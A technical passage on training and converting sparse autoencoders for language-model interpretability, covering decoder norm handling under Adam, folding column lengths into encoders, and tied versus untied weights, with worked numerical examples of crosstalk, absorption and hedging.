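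The column grew even though the step was perpendicular to it because, by Pythagoras, a perpendicular step of length $s$ changes a unit-norm column's length to $\sqrt{1+s^2}$. The increase is tiny at realistic learning rates, but it accumulates. With a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, 200,000 steps and 512 entries per column, perpendicular steps of the largest size Adam normally takes would stretch a column to a length of about 1.12 if nothing rescaled it.

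### Why rescaling alone misleads Adam

Rescaling without the projection would be simpler. A training guide by Stevens recommends rescaling the decoder at every step, which takes one line of code. With plain gradient descent, the two methods would give similar results. In the example, rescaling alone turns the column by 4.9 degrees and projection turns it by 4.6.

Adam behaves differently because it keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. It moves the weight by the learning rate times the first average, divided by the square root of the second. Without projection, both averages include the part of the gradient parallel to the column, which the rescaling then cancels.

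Under an L1 penalty, that component persists even when the column already points the right way. In the earlier shrinkage example, a feature of strength 2 had an activation of only 1.5. If its column is $d = (0.6,\ 0.8)$, the reconstruction falls short by $0.5\,d$. The gradient for the column is then

$$-2 \times 1.5 \times 0.5\,d = -1.5\,d = (-0.9,\ -1.2).$$

This gradient is entirely parallel to the column. It calls for a longer column and no change of direction.

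Adam turns the column anyway, because its first step moves both entries by the full learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, far larger than would be used in practice, the column becomes $(0.7,\ 0.9)$, and rescaling brings it to $(0.614,\ 0.789)$, one degree from the correct direction. Further steps would turn it towards $(0.707,\ 0.707)$ until the growing reconstruction error counteracted the turn. With projection, the gradient is zero and the column doesn't move.

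Adam's running average of squared gradients causes a second problem. Here it would settle near the squares of 0.9 and 1.2, so Adam would divide the part of the gradient that turns the column by roughly 0.9 and 1.2. If that part is only a tenth as large as those values, the column turns much more slowly than it would if the gradient were projected first.

Bricken and colleagues started with rescaling alone. When they added the projection, they saw a "small but real reduction in total loss". They gave no figure and ran no rigorous ablations, and they put this change last in a list ordered roughly by importance. Projection is worth including because it takes only one dot product and one subtraction per column, but it probably won't determine whether an autoencoder is good.

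The final rescaling is still necessary with projection. If Adam's first step uses the projected gradient $(0.64,\ -0.48)$ with a learning rate of 0.1, the column moves to $(0.5,\ 0.9)$. Its length is then 1.03, compared with 1.003 after plain gradient descent. AI Safety Foundation's *Linear layer with unit norm weights*, the documentation for a decoder layer that projects gradients automatically, also requires rescaling after every step and gives Adam's momentum as the reason. Momentum mixes in gradients from earlier steps, which were perpendicular to the column's direction at the time rather than its current direction. Adam also divides each entry of the gradient by a different number, which can tilt the step away from perpendicular even without momentum, as it does in this example.

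### Implementation details

Many training runs clip the gradient, which means capping its overall length. The projection should happen before clipping. Otherwise, the gradient components parallel to the decoder columns count towards the cap and can shrink the updates to all the other weights.

Code for the rescaling also has to use the right axis of the decoder matrix. SAELens, an open-source library for training and analysing sparse autoencoders, stores the transpose of $W_{\text{dec}}$, so each decoder column is a row of its matrix. Normalising the wrong axis raises no error, but it would change the columns of the two-column dictionary to $(0.857,\ 0)$ and $(0.514,\ 1)$, with lengths of about 0.86 and 1.12.

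To replace a dead latent, Bricken and colleagues pick an input at random, favouring those that the autoencoder reconstructs badly, and rescale it to length 1 to make the new decoder column. They point the encoder row in the same direction, with a fifth of the average length of the live rows, and set the encoder bias to zero. They also reset Adam's averages for every weight they changed, since the old averages come from gradients for the replaced weights.

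### Starting lengths for free columns

Columns with unconstrained norms need a starting length, but no projection or rescaling. In its April 2024 recipe, Anthropic starts the columns in random directions, all with the same length, between 0.05 and 1. The researchers based this length, usually about 0.1, on $n$ and $m$ and called their choice "unprincipled".

A rough calculation suggests how the length should depend on $n$ and $m$. At the start of training the biases are zero and the encoder is the decoder's transpose, so a latent whose column has length $\ell$ and unit direction $u$ contributes $\ell^2\,\text{ReLU}(u\cdot x)\,u$. Averaged over random directions, this equals $\ell^2 x/(2n)$. The $m$ latents together give

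$$\hat{x} \approx \frac{m\,\ell^2}{2n}\,x,$$

which matches the input when $\ell = \sqrt{2n/m}$. A dictionary with 200 times as many latents as dimensions should therefore start at 0.1. The ends of Anthropic's range, 1 and 0.05, correspond to $m = 2n$ and $m = 800n$.

If $\ell$ stays at 0.1 while $m$ grows to $2{,}000n$, the first reconstructions are about ten times too large. This fits Anthropic's observation that the reconstruction loss at initialisation increases with $m$, which its researchers suspected might cause problems for very large dictionaries. An older version of SAELens also uses 0.1 by default, with a note in the source code to make the value depend on $m$ and $n$.

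Anthropic's January 2025 recipe draws each decoder entry uniformly between $-1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the columns start with a length of about 0.58 for any $n$. The recipe scales down the initial encoder for large dictionaries instead. An earlier version of the note mistakenly gave the range as $\pm 1/n$. For $n = 512$, that would produce columns only 0.026 long, so any code copied from the original version is worth checking.

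### Folding the lengths into the encoder

When the columns have different lengths, the strength of a latent is $f_i\lVert d_i\rVert$, so $f_i$ alone is not comparable between latents. To simplify the analysis, Anthropic therefore rescales its autoencoders after training so that every column has unit length. It multiplies each encoder row and encoder bias by the column length $\ell_i$, divides the column by $\ell_i$ and leaves the decoder bias unchanged. The code should store the lengths before it overwrites the columns, because rescaling the encoder requires the original lengths.

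For example, take the columns $(0.5,\ 0)$ and $(0.6,\ 0.8)$, with lengths 0.5 and 1. Let the encoder rows be $(2,\ -1.5)$ and $(0,\ 1.25)$, with all biases zero. The input $(2.7,\ 1.6)$ has the code $(3,\ 2)$, and the reconstruction is exact:

$$3\,(0.5,\ 0) + 2\,(0.6,\ 0.8) = (2.7,\ 1.6).$$

Folding changes the first row to $(1,\ -0.75)$ and the first column to $(1,\ 0)$. The code becomes $(1.5,\ 2)$, which gives the same reconstruction.

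The decoder bias does not change, because no activation multiplies it. It also stays the same if the encoder subtracts it from the input, since the factor $\ell_i$ then multiplies the whole product $w_i\cdot(x - b_{\text{dec}})$.

In a JumpReLU autoencoder, folding must also multiply each threshold by $\ell_i$. Suppose the first latent has a threshold of 2. Folding reduces its pre-activation from 3 to 1.5, so the threshold must fall by the same factor, to 1. If it stayed at 2, the latent would switch off and the squared error would rise from 0 to 2.25.

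The January 2025 recipe uses JumpReLU but repeats the folding formulas from April without adding one for the thresholds. Anthropic's code may well scale the thresholds, but implementing only the printed formulas will change the autoencoder's output whenever the column lengths differ from 1.

The same recipe stores the logarithm of each threshold, $t_i = \log\theta_i$, so the correct update is to add $\log\ell_i$:

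$$t_i' = t_i + \log \ell_i .$$

Multiplying $t_i$ by $\ell_i$ is an easy mistake. In the example, it would give a threshold of 1.41 instead of 1. The latent would still be active at 1.5, so you would not notice the error from this input, but any folded pre-activation between 1 and 1.41 would wrongly become zero.

In the SAELens version of the gated autoencoder, the magnitude path uses the gate's weights multiplied by $\exp(r_i)$, where $r_i$ is one learned number per latent. Folding should multiply the shared weights and both encoder biases by $\ell_i$ but leave $r_i$ unchanged, because scaling the shared weights already rescales the weights of both paths.

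If a decoder column has length zero, the code has to skip the division, replace the column with any unit-norm column, and set its encoder row and bias to zero.

### Folding under TopK

Folding columns of unequal length can change how TopK ranks latents. With $k = 1$, the autoencoder in the example keeps the first latent, because 3 is larger than 2, and its reconstruction is $(1.5,\ 0)$, with a squared error of 4. After folding, the activations are 1.5 and 2, so TopK keeps the second latent. The reconstruction becomes $(1.2,\ 1.6)$ and the squared error falls to 2.25.

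The folded autoencoder happens to be more accurate on this input, but it is a different autoencoder, so measurements or explanations of the original's latents may not apply to it.

OpenMOSS's training library has an option to rank latents by $f_i\lVert d_i\rVert$ during training, which avoids the problem. Each selected latent still outputs $f_i$, not the product.

Version 6.14.0 of SAELens, from October 2025, added a feature that rescales the decoder of TopK autoencoders as they train (SAELens, *Releases*, 2025). If all the columns end up with the same length, folding can't change the ranking. An autoencoder trained with an earlier version may have columns of different lengths, so it is safest to measure them before folding.

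If an existing TopK autoencoder has unequal columns, the converted version can store the old column lengths $\ell_i$ and rank latents by $f_i'/\ell_i$. This ratio is the original activation, so TopK selects the same latents.

BatchTopK autoencoders are easier to convert because they can use a fixed threshold after training. According to SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the library saves them as JumpReLU autoencoders for this purpose. Folding is then exact as long as it also scales the thresholds, which turns one shared threshold into a separate one for each latent. With a shared threshold of 2.5, only the first latent in the example is active. After folding, the thresholds are 1.25 and 2.5 and the activations are 1.5 and 2, so the same latent is active.

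### Undoing a constant rescaling of the inputs

Both Anthropic recipes multiply all the activation vectors in the dataset by one constant before training,

$$s = \frac{\sqrt{n}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x\rVert\right]},$$

so that their average length is $\sqrt{n}$. This is meant to make a given sparsity coefficient equally strong for language models of different sizes. The trained autoencoder then expects $sx$ as its input and returns an approximation of $sx$. To use it on the original activations, one can multiply every input by $s$ and divide every output by $s$, or build the constant into the weights.

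An autoencoder trained on inputs multiplied by $s$ can be converted to take unscaled inputs in two ways. The first multiplies the encoder matrix by $s$ and divides the decoder matrix and decoder bias by $s$, which leaves the code unchanged. The second divides both biases and any thresholds by $s$. This leaves both matrices, and therefore the decoder columns, unchanged, but divides all the feature activations by $s$.

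Suppose $s = 0.5$ and the original activation is $(5.2,\ 1.6)$. The autoencoder receives $(2.6,\ 0.8)$, which has the code $(2,\ 1)$ in the two-column dictionary. The first method keeps this code and doubles the columns to $(2,\ 0)$ and $(1.2,\ 1.6)$. The second keeps the unit-norm columns and doubles the code to $(4,\ 2)$. Both reconstruct $(5.2,\ 1.6)$. Folding the column norms of the first version into its code produces the second.

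| Parameter | Folding column lengths | Undoing $s$, same code | Undoing $s$, same columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder row $w_i$ | $\times\,\ell_i$ | $\times\,s$ | unchanged |
| Encoder bias $b_i$ | $\times\,\ell_i$ | unchanged | $\div\,s$ |
| Threshold $\theta_i$ | $\times\,\ell_i$ | unchanged | $\div\,s$ |
| Decoder column $d_i$ | $\div\,\ell_i$ | $\div\,s$ | unchanged |
| Decoder bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ | unchanged | $\div\,s$ | $\div\,s$ |
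| Activation $f_i$ | $\times\,\ell_i$ | unchanged | $\div\,s$ |

Undoing $s$ is safe for TopK because it changes every activation by the same factor or not at all.

The conversion has to use the value of $s$ from training, because a new estimate from different text would give a slightly different number. The older SAELens code estimates $s$ from 1,000 batches by default.

SAELens also has an option that rescales each activation vector separately to length $\sqrt{n}$ and restores the original scale after decoding. The scaling factor depends on the input, so no fixed change to the weights can replace it, and the converted autoencoder has to keep the normalisation.

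### Testing the conversion

A short numerical test catches most conversion mistakes. Run both autoencoders on a few thousand activation vectors from the language model and compute the largest relative difference between their reconstructions,

$$\max_x \frac{\lVert \hat{x}_{\text{new}} - \hat{x}_{\text{old}}\rVert}{\lVert \hat{x}_{\text{old}}\rVert}.$$

If the conversion also undoes a rescaling of the inputs, $\hat{x}_{\text{old}}$ is the original autoencoder's output for $sx$, divided by $s$.

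The result will rarely be exactly zero because of rounding. In single precision, the gap between 1 and the next number is about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$. In *Norms of decoder weights*, sjgerstner measured the decoder norms of a set of Google's transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that predict a layer's output from its input. The largest deviation from 1 was about $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$, or two of these gaps. Reconstructions add up many terms, so a relative difference of $10^{-6}$ or even $10^{-5}$ is no cause for concern, but a difference of $10^{-2}$ in single precision suggests a mistake. The test is much less useful in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, because the gap above 1 is about 0.008.

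Matching reconstructions give little evidence about latents that were inactive throughout the test. Comparing the pre-activations of all latents can check those too. After folding, each pre-activation should equal $\ell_i$ times its old value, and each threshold should have changed by the same factor. Real activation vectors are better for this than random ones, which may activate few latents or none.

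With JumpReLU or TopK, a correct conversion can still occasionally produce a large difference. Rounding can change whether a latent is active if its pre-activation is very close to the threshold or to the activation of a competing latent. Repeating the test in double precision should remove nearly all of these cases, but an error caused by a missing factor will remain.

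## Tying the encoder to the decoder, or leaving it free

An untied autoencoder learns two matrices, one for encoding and one for decoding. A tied autoencoder learns only the decoder matrix and encodes with its transpose:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \quad\text{(untied)}, \qquad f = \sigma(W_{\text{dec}}^\top x + b_{\text{enc}}) \quad\text{(tied)}.$$

Tied and untied autoencoders use the same decoding equation. Both also have two separate biases, because one has $m$ entries and the other $n$. An untied autoencoder therefore has $2mn + m + n$ parameters and a tied one has $mn + m + n$. The autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely has $n = 512$ and $m = 4{,}096$, which gives 4,198,912 parameters untied and 2,101,760 tied. They also estimated that an autoencoder with a million latents on a layer of 10,000 neurons would need about 20 billion parameters.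 Tying would save nearly half of those parameters but much less computation, because a tied autoencoder still multiplies by its matrix twice.

Tied weights come from older autoencoders, which researchers used to learn compact codes and to initialise deep networks. An untied autoencoder could learn to copy its input without finding any structure in it. With sigmoid hidden units, for example, it could make its encoder weights tiny, so that every unit stayed on the nearly linear part of the sigmoid, and then undo the scaling with large decoder weights. Tying prevented this and halved the number of weights to fit. Cunningham and colleagues kept tied weights in 2023 when they trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of small language models. Bricken and colleagues untied them a few weeks later, and most later designs have done the same.

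### Crosstalk in the two-column dictionary

With unit-norm columns and no bias, a tied latent's activation is the component of the input along its column. This gives the correct code if the columns are perpendicular. In the two-column dictionary, with $d_1 = (1,\ 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6,\ 0.8)$, the input $d_1$ should have the code $(1,\ 0)$, but the tied encoder returns $(1,\ 0.6)$.

A negative encoder bias can remove the false response, but it also weakens the correct one. A bias of $-0.6$ on both latents sets the second to zero but reduces the first to 0.4, so the squared error is 0.36, the same as without the bias. A bias of $-0.3$ gives the lowest squared error for this input, 0.072, but leaves both latents active.

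The untied encoder can use the rows

$$w_1 = (1,\ -0.75), \qquad w_2 = (0,\ 1.25).$$

Each row is perpendicular to the other latent's column, so the input $d_1$ gives $(1,\ 0)$ and $d_2$ gives $(0,\ 1)$. The table also shows the input $(2.6,\ 0.8)$, whose correct code is $(2,\ 1)$.

| Encoder | Code for $d_1$ | Squared error | Code for $(2.6,\ 0.8)$ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied, no bias | (1, 0.6) | 0.36 | (2.6, 2.2) | 2.66 |
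| Tied, bias −0.3 | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.072 | (2.3, 1.9) | 1.22 |
| Tied, bias −0.6 | (0.4, 0) | 0.36 | (2, 1.6) | 0.36 |
| Tied, threshold 0.7 | (1, 0) | 0 | (2.6, 2.2) | 2.66 |
| Untied | (1, 0) | 0 | (2, 1) | 0 |

No fixed bias can correct for crosstalk on every input, because crosstalk grows with the strength of the feature that causes it. On the second input, the first latent is 0.6 too high and the second is 1.2 too high.

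The fourth encoder in the table uses JumpReLU and encodes $d_1$ perfectly even with tied weights. Bricken and colleagues argued for untying the weights in ReLU autoencoders, and part of their argument is weaker for JumpReLU and TopK, which can remove a small false response without shrinking the true one. But neither can correct the crosstalk between two active latents, as the last two columns show.

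Each untied row has a cosine of 0.8 with its column, so it needs a length of 1.25 for the latent to respond to that column with exactly 1. The extra length also amplifies any noise in the input by a factor of 1.25. For two columns with a cosine of 0.95, the rows would need a length of 3.2. An encoder trained on noisy activations should therefore cancel only some of the crosstalk between very similar columns.

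Bricken and colleagues describe the untied encoder as a linear approximation to a sparse coding algorithm that takes many steps. The two-column dictionary shows what they mean. A simple algorithm of this kind starts with an empty code, measures how much of the input is still unexplained along each column, adds that amount to the code, sets negative entries to zero and repeats. For the input $d_1$ with no sparsity penalty, it produces

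$$(1,\ 0.6) \to (0.64,\ 0) \to (1,\ 0.216) \to (0.87,\ 0) \to (1,\ 0.078) \to \dots$$

and converges to $(1,\ 0)$. The first step is exactly the tied encoder. Every later step corrects for what the other latents have already explained, and the tilted rows of an untied encoder make much of that correction in one pass.

Lamsiyah and colleagues cite Sun and colleagues (2026) on the gap that remains between a shared encoder and a separate search for the best code for each input. They add that closing this gap would not show that the codes correspond to the intended linguistic features.

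### What untying can achieve in a real dictionary

The two rows above form the inverse of the decoder matrix, which exists only because the example has as many columns as dimensions. Real dictionaries are overcomplete, meaning they have more columns than dimensions. If we add the column $d_3 = (0,\ 1)$, no encoder row can isolate $d_2$, because the row would have to be perpendicular to both $d_1$ and $d_3$, and the only such vector in the plane is zero.

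The bias and the ReLU can still help. With a bias of $-2.5$, the row $(2.5,\ 2.5)$ returns 1 for $d_2$ and 0 for both $d_1$ and $d_3$. But it returns 2.5 for $d_1 + d_3$, which does not contain $d_2$. The encoder works as long as the two neighbours do not occur together.

A short calculation gives the limit for any size of dictionary. Let $G = W_{\text{enc}}W_{\text{dec}}$, so that $G_{ij}$ is the response of latent $i$ to column $j$ before the bias. Without crosstalk, $G$ would be the $m \times m$ identity matrix, but its rank cannot exceed $n$. If every latent responds to its own column with 1, the mean square of the other entries is at least

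$$\frac{m - n}{n\,(m - 1)}.$$

For $n = 512$ and $m = 4{,}096$, the typical crosstalk between two latents is therefore at least 0.041. This limit applies to both tied and untied encoders, and a tied encoder reaches it if the columns spread out as evenly as possible.

Untying therefore cannot eliminate crosstalk on average. It helps where columns bunch together, and it lets training change where the remaining crosstalk falls. False responses do no harm if they are negative, because ReLU removes them, and little harm between features that rarely occur together.

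Trained dictionaries do contain such bunches. Bricken and colleagues found three latents for different kinds of base64 text, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. Their decoder columns are similar, and their encoder rows are also similar, but less so. Bricken and colleagues concluded, from the weights of untied autoencoders alone, that untying increases what a dictionary of a given size can represent.

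### How far trained encoders move from their decoders

The cosine between a latent's encoder row and its decoder column is 1 in a tied autoencoder. In untied ones it is lower, by widely varying amounts. Nanda found a median of 0.5, or 60 degrees, on a one-layer model. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* reports an average of about 0.8, or 37 degrees, in most layers of Gemma-2-9B and about 0.55 in the early ones. The averages for Llama-3.1-8B are well below Gemma's at every depth.

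Even the low values are far from chance, because two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions have a cosine close to zero. It is less clear why the two models differ. Their autoencoders come from separate collections, and the Llama dictionaries have 32,768 latents while the Gemma ones have 16,384. More columns in a similar space mean more crosstalk to avoid, which would lower the cosine, but differences in training could matter just as much.

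The paper also compared encoder rows with the vectors that represent input tokens, and decoder columns with the vectors that score output tokens. It counted how many latents matched a coherent group of tokens on each side. In Llama, the encoder matches were common in the first layers and almost vanished after the first third of the model. The decoder matches started near zero and rose to more than half of all latents in the last layer. So an early latent would detect a token but write something else, and a single shared direction could not do both well.

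This result is weaker evidence for untying than it looks, because Llama uses different vectors for input and output tokens, so the two counts would differ even for a tied autoencoder. In Gemma, which uses the same vectors for both, the two counts followed a similar curve across the layers.

In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained TopK autoencoders on the embeddings of about 425,000 scientific abstracts (an embedding is one vector that summarises a whole text). They matched latents between autoencoders of different sizes by comparing only their decoder columns, because a latent's encoder weights also depend on which other latents it has to be distinguished from.

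A low cosine similarity between a latent's untied encoder and decoder directions shows that training separated them, but not that the latents are better as a result.

### Absorption

An untied encoder can also produce sparser activations by misrepresenting the input. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, describe a latent that seems to track cities in the United States but is inactive for New York and Detroit, where latents for those cities are active instead. This is called absorption, and it happens when a specific latent takes over part of a general one. Anyone using the general latent to find American cities would miss some of them without warning.

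Suppose the first coordinate of a two-dimensional activation represents being an American city and the second represents being Detroit. Another American city gives $(1,\ 0)$. Detroit gives $(1,\ 1)$, because it is always an American city too. Two untied autoencoders can reconstruct both inputs exactly:

| | Separate latents | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder columns | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) |
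| Encoder rows | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, −1) and (0, 1.41) |
| Code for another city | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Code for Detroit | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

The absorbed version needs only one active latent for Detroit, with an activation of 1.41 instead of a total of 2. If 30% of inputs are other American cities and 10% are Detroit, the average L1 penalty falls by about 12% and L0 falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Both the L1 penalty and a direct penalty on the number of active latents therefore favour the absorbed version. Under TopK with $k = 1$, only the absorbed version reconstructs Detroit.

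Absorption can occur even when the hierarchy is imperfect. If the second feature sometimes occurs without the first, the absorbed latent wrongly adds the first feature to the reconstruction, which increases the error. With $\lambda = 0.32$, full absorption still has the lower loss if the second feature occurs alone less than about a sixth as often as it occurs with the first.

Chanin and colleagues showed that better optimisation would not solve the problem. They built synthetic data with one general feature, active on 25% of inputs, and three specific features. Each specific feature occurred only with the general one, on 15% of the inputs that contained it. They started an untied autoencoder at the correct solution, but training moved it away by subtracting some of each specific feature from the general latent's encoder row.

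Tied weights rule out this arrangement. The general latent can be inactive on Detroit only if its encoder row contains a negative amount of the Detroit direction, and tied weights would put the same negative amount in its decoder column, adding error to the reconstruction of every other city. If a tied encoder used the absorbed columns $(1,\ 0)$ and $(0.71,\ 0.71)$ without biases, Detroit would have the code $(1,\ 1.41)$ and the reconstruction $(2,\ 1)$, with a squared error of 1, while the separate columns give no error.

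Training on synthetic data has confirmed this. With four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, one of which occurred only together with another, an untied autoencoder learned an absorbed pair, while a tied one recovered all four features. The tied autoencoder also recovered ten features packed into nine dimensions, with cosines of about 0.1 between them. But it could no longer reconstruct its inputs perfectly, because it could not cancel the crosstalk between features.

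### The same weights under two descriptions

The absorbed encoder rows are the exact inverse of the absorbed columns, as are the rows $(1,\ -0.75)$ and $(0,\ 1.25)$ that cancelled crosstalk in the two-column dictionary. In both cases the columns overlap, with similar cosines of 0.71 and 0.6, and the rows tilt away from each other. We therefore can't tell from the weights alone whether an encoder sensibly separates two overlapping features or hides a general feature inside a specific one.

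The column $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ may represent a separate feature of the language model that points partly the same way as $(1,\ 0)$, or a mixture of 0.6 of the general feature $(1,\ 0)$ and 0.8 of a specific feature $(0,\ 1)$. Similarly, the three base64 latents may be separate features with similar directions, or special cases that each contain a general base64 feature.

Tied weights favour the second description even when it is wrong. Suppose $d_1$ and $d_2$ are separate features that occur one at a time. A tied autoencoder with the correct columns has crosstalk, but one with the columns $(1,\ 0)$ and $(0,\ 1)$ reconstructs both inputs perfectly, with the codes $(1,\ 0)$ and $(0.6,\ 0.8)$. Its second column is 37 degrees from $d_2$, and its first latent is active whenever $d_2$ occurs. An untied autoencoder with a sparsity penalty would keep the correct columns and use one latent for each input.

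Whether to tie the weights therefore depends on how features in language models overlap. Tying removes an error if most overlaps come from hierarchies of nearly perpendicular features, but introduces one if the model represents separate but similar concepts with similar directions.

Labelled data can help tell the two cases apart. The absorption test in SAEBench uses the first letter of a word as its general feature. It looks for words on which a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations) identifies the letter correctly but the autoencoder's main latents for that letter are inactive. It then checks whether another active latent has a column that points along the probe's direction. This works only for properties that someone already knows how to label, which excludes most of the features people hope to discover with a sparse autoencoder.

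### Hedging

Tying does not help with a different failure, which Chanin and colleagues call hedging. It occurs when an autoencoder has too few latents to give each feature its own. A latent then mixes two correlated features, instead of representing one well and ignoring the other, because the mixture has a lower reconstruction error.

In the city example, the input is $(1,\ 0)$ 30% of the time, $(1,\ 1)$ 10% of the time, and zero otherwise. A tied autoencoder with one latent, a unit-norm column and no bias could use the correct column $(1,\ 0)$, but it would miss the second coordinate of every Detroit input, for an average squared error of 0.10. The best column is about $(0.96,\ 0.29)$, which lowers the error to 0.07. The latent then includes some of the Detroit feature and activates slightly more strongly for Detroit than for other cities.

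Chanin and colleagues analysed this case, among others, using tied weights. They also tried swapping the two probabilities, so that the specific feature occurred with the general one more often than not, and adding an L1 penalty with a coefficient of 0.1. The loss was always lowest when the column mixed the two features. With the probabilities swapped and no penalty, the best column is about $(0.76,\ 0.65)$, so the latent represents the two features almost equally.

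Hedging distorts the encoder row and the decoder column in the same way, so tying them cannot prevent it. In one experiment, an untied autoencoder with a single latent was trained on data with two features in 50 dimensions. The general feature occurred on 25% of inputs, and the specific feature occurred on a fifth of those. In both the encoder and the decoder, the latent's cosine similarity with the specific feature was about a quarter of its cosine similarity with the general one.

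The same researchers then changed how the two features were related. In one case, the second feature could also occur alone but was twice as likely when the first was present. The latent still mixed in the second feature under a weak L1 penalty but not under a strong one, because mixing it in makes the latent active more often, which a strong penalty discourages. In the other case, the second feature was less likely when the first was present. The latent then mixed in a negative amount of the second feature, and a stronger penalty made no difference because the negative amount never activates the latent. With a second latent, the autoencoder learned both features correctly in both cases, even with a weak penalty.

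To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B for 250 million tokens, added 64 latents and trained for another 250 million. They also continued training a copy without the new latents. If an old latent's decoder column had included part of a feature, it should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. They therefore projected the difference between the two versions' old columns onto the new columns, and subtracted the result of doing the same with random columns.

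In one case, the new latent tracked links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most in its direction tracked the HTML attribute "rel", which web pages use for such links, among other things.

The measured amount of hedging was above zero at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents. It was by far the highest at widths of 4,096 and below, and layer and L0 affected it much less. BatchTopK autoencoders hedged more than those with an L1 penalty, which fits the synthetic result that a penalty can discourage some mixtures.

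As a dictionary grows, absorption gets worse and hedging gets milder. If tying does prevent absorption in language models, it should therefore help most in wide dictionaries, and it is unlikely to fix a narrow one, where hedging is the larger problem.

### Reducing absorption without tying

Matryoshka autoencoders use the loss to discourage absorption. The first few hundred latents must reconstruct the input on their own, then the first few thousand, and so on up to the full dictionary. If a general latent in the first group failed to fire on Detroit because a specific latent in a later group covered it, the first group would reconstruct Detroit badly, which the loss penalizes. But each group is in effect a narrow autoencoder, so its latents are subject to hedging.

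Chanin and colleagues noticed that absorption adds a negative amount of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder row, while hedging adds a positive amount. They gave the loss of each group its own weight so that the two errors would cancel. In their synthetic data with three equally common specific features, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group gave almost perfect latents. When the specific features had different frequencies, no single weight was right for all three.

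They also trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B, each with five nested groups, and gave each group a constant fraction of the weight of the next larger one. A fraction of about 0.75 gave better results than either a standard or an ordinary matryoshka autoencoder on several benchmarks, including one for detecting known concepts with a single latent. None of the encoders were tied to their decoders, so tying is not the only way to limit absorption.

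### Recovery theorems for tied weights

Theoretical work often assumes tied weights because there is then only one matrix to analyse. A simple result of this kind shows what the assumption provides. Suppose the decoder columns are the true features, no two have a dot product larger than $\mu$ in absolute value, and $k$ of them are present with strength 1. The response of a latent whose feature is absent is at most $k\mu$. The response of a latent whose feature is present is at least $1 - (k-1)\mu$. One threshold can separate the two groups whenever

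$$(2k - 1)\,\mu < 1.$$

Nothing in this argument depends on which features occur together, so a hierarchy does no harm.

The condition is strict, however. With 50 active features, $\mu$ must be below about 0.01, but two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.016. Crosstalk from 50 features partly cancels and usually adds up to only about 0.11, so a tied encoder will often work even when the theorem doesn't apply. Separation is harder when features differ in strength, because crosstalk from strong features can exceed the true response to a weak one.

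The argument also assumes the correct columns, but a trained autoencoder has to find them. The hedging example shows that a tied autoencoder can have its lowest loss at the wrong column. Some theorems do address learning. Lamsiyah and colleagues mention an analysis by Cui and colleagues (2026) of when autoencoders recover the true features under an idealised tied-weight model, but they caution that its assumptions limit how far it applies to language model activations.

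### The missing comparison

The evidence for tying comes mainly from synthetic data, and the evidence for untying comes mainly from inspecting untied weights. Bricken and colleagues did not publish a controlled comparison with a tied autoencoder, and Chanin and colleagues did not train a tied autoencoder on a language model. Comparing the results of Bricken and colleagues with those of Cunningham's group does not isolate the effect of tying, because the two studies also differed in the language model, the layer and the bias terms.

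A useful experiment would train tied and untied autoencoders on the same activations and compare the language model's loss and the amount of absorption at the same L0. It would include two tied dictionaries, one with as many latents as the untied autoencoder and one with about twice as many, to match its parameter count. JumpReLU or BatchTopK would make the comparison fairer than ReLU, because a tied ReLU encoder has to shrink its true responses to suppress false ones. The tied version would probably reconstruct less accurately at a given L0, but it is unclear how much of the untied version's advantage comes from absorption.

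A two-stage alternative would train a tied autoencoder first, then freeze its decoder and train the encoder freely. This would prevent absorption in the city example, because absorption requires the encoder and decoder to change together. With the columns fixed at $(1,\ 0)$ and $(0,\ 1)$, turning off the general latent on Detroit adds 1 to the squared error, since the specific column has no general component to replace it. However, the frozen columns would keep any distortion that tying had caused.

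### Tied initialisation

Recent training methods usually tie the weights only at initialization. The encoder starts as the decoder's transpose, sometimes rescaled, and both matrices then train freely. The free training keeps the capacity of an untied autoencoder, and the tied start is meant to reduce the number of dead latents.

To see why it could help, consider a single latent with a unit-norm column $d$ at the beginning of training. If its encoder row is $g\,d$ for some positive $g$, the latent is active only when $d \cdot x$ is positive. Its contribution then changes the squared error by

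$$-(2g - g^2)\,(d\cdot x)^2,$$

which is an improvement for any $g$ below 2. If the encoder row is instead a random direction unrelated to $d$, the latent is as likely to be active when $d \cdot x$ is negative as when it is positive. An activation of $a$ then increases the squared error by $a^2$ on average. Gradient descent raises the activations of the first kind of latent and lowers about half of those of the second. An L1 penalty lowers them further, and a latent that falls to zero on every input no longer receives a gradient from the reconstruction.

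Researchers have nearly always combined tied initialisation with other changes. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe also changed the sparsity penalty. Gao and colleagues added an extra loss for dead latents. O'Neill and colleagues did the same, and initialised their encoder rows parallel to the decoder columns. They saw dead latents only in their runs with $k = 16$, and those latents had recovered by the end of training. They also tried matching the initial length of the encoder rows to the inputs, which made little difference.

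Bricken and colleagues instead initialised both matrices from a standard random distribution. When they replaced dead latents, they pointed each latent's encoder row and decoder column in the same direction, which worked better than giving both new random weights. This supports tied initialisation only indirectly, because the shared direction also came from a badly reconstructed input, which may explain the improvement.

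Chanin and colleagues provide some evidence that a tied start is not enough to keep latents alive under a strong L1 penalty. The latents they added to their trained autoencoders started with identical encoder and decoder directions, with a length of 0.1. Under a strong L1 penalty, most of these new latents died quickly unless the researchers lowered the penalty and gradually raised it again. In the BatchTopK autoencoders, which had the extra loss for dead latents, ordinary training was enough.

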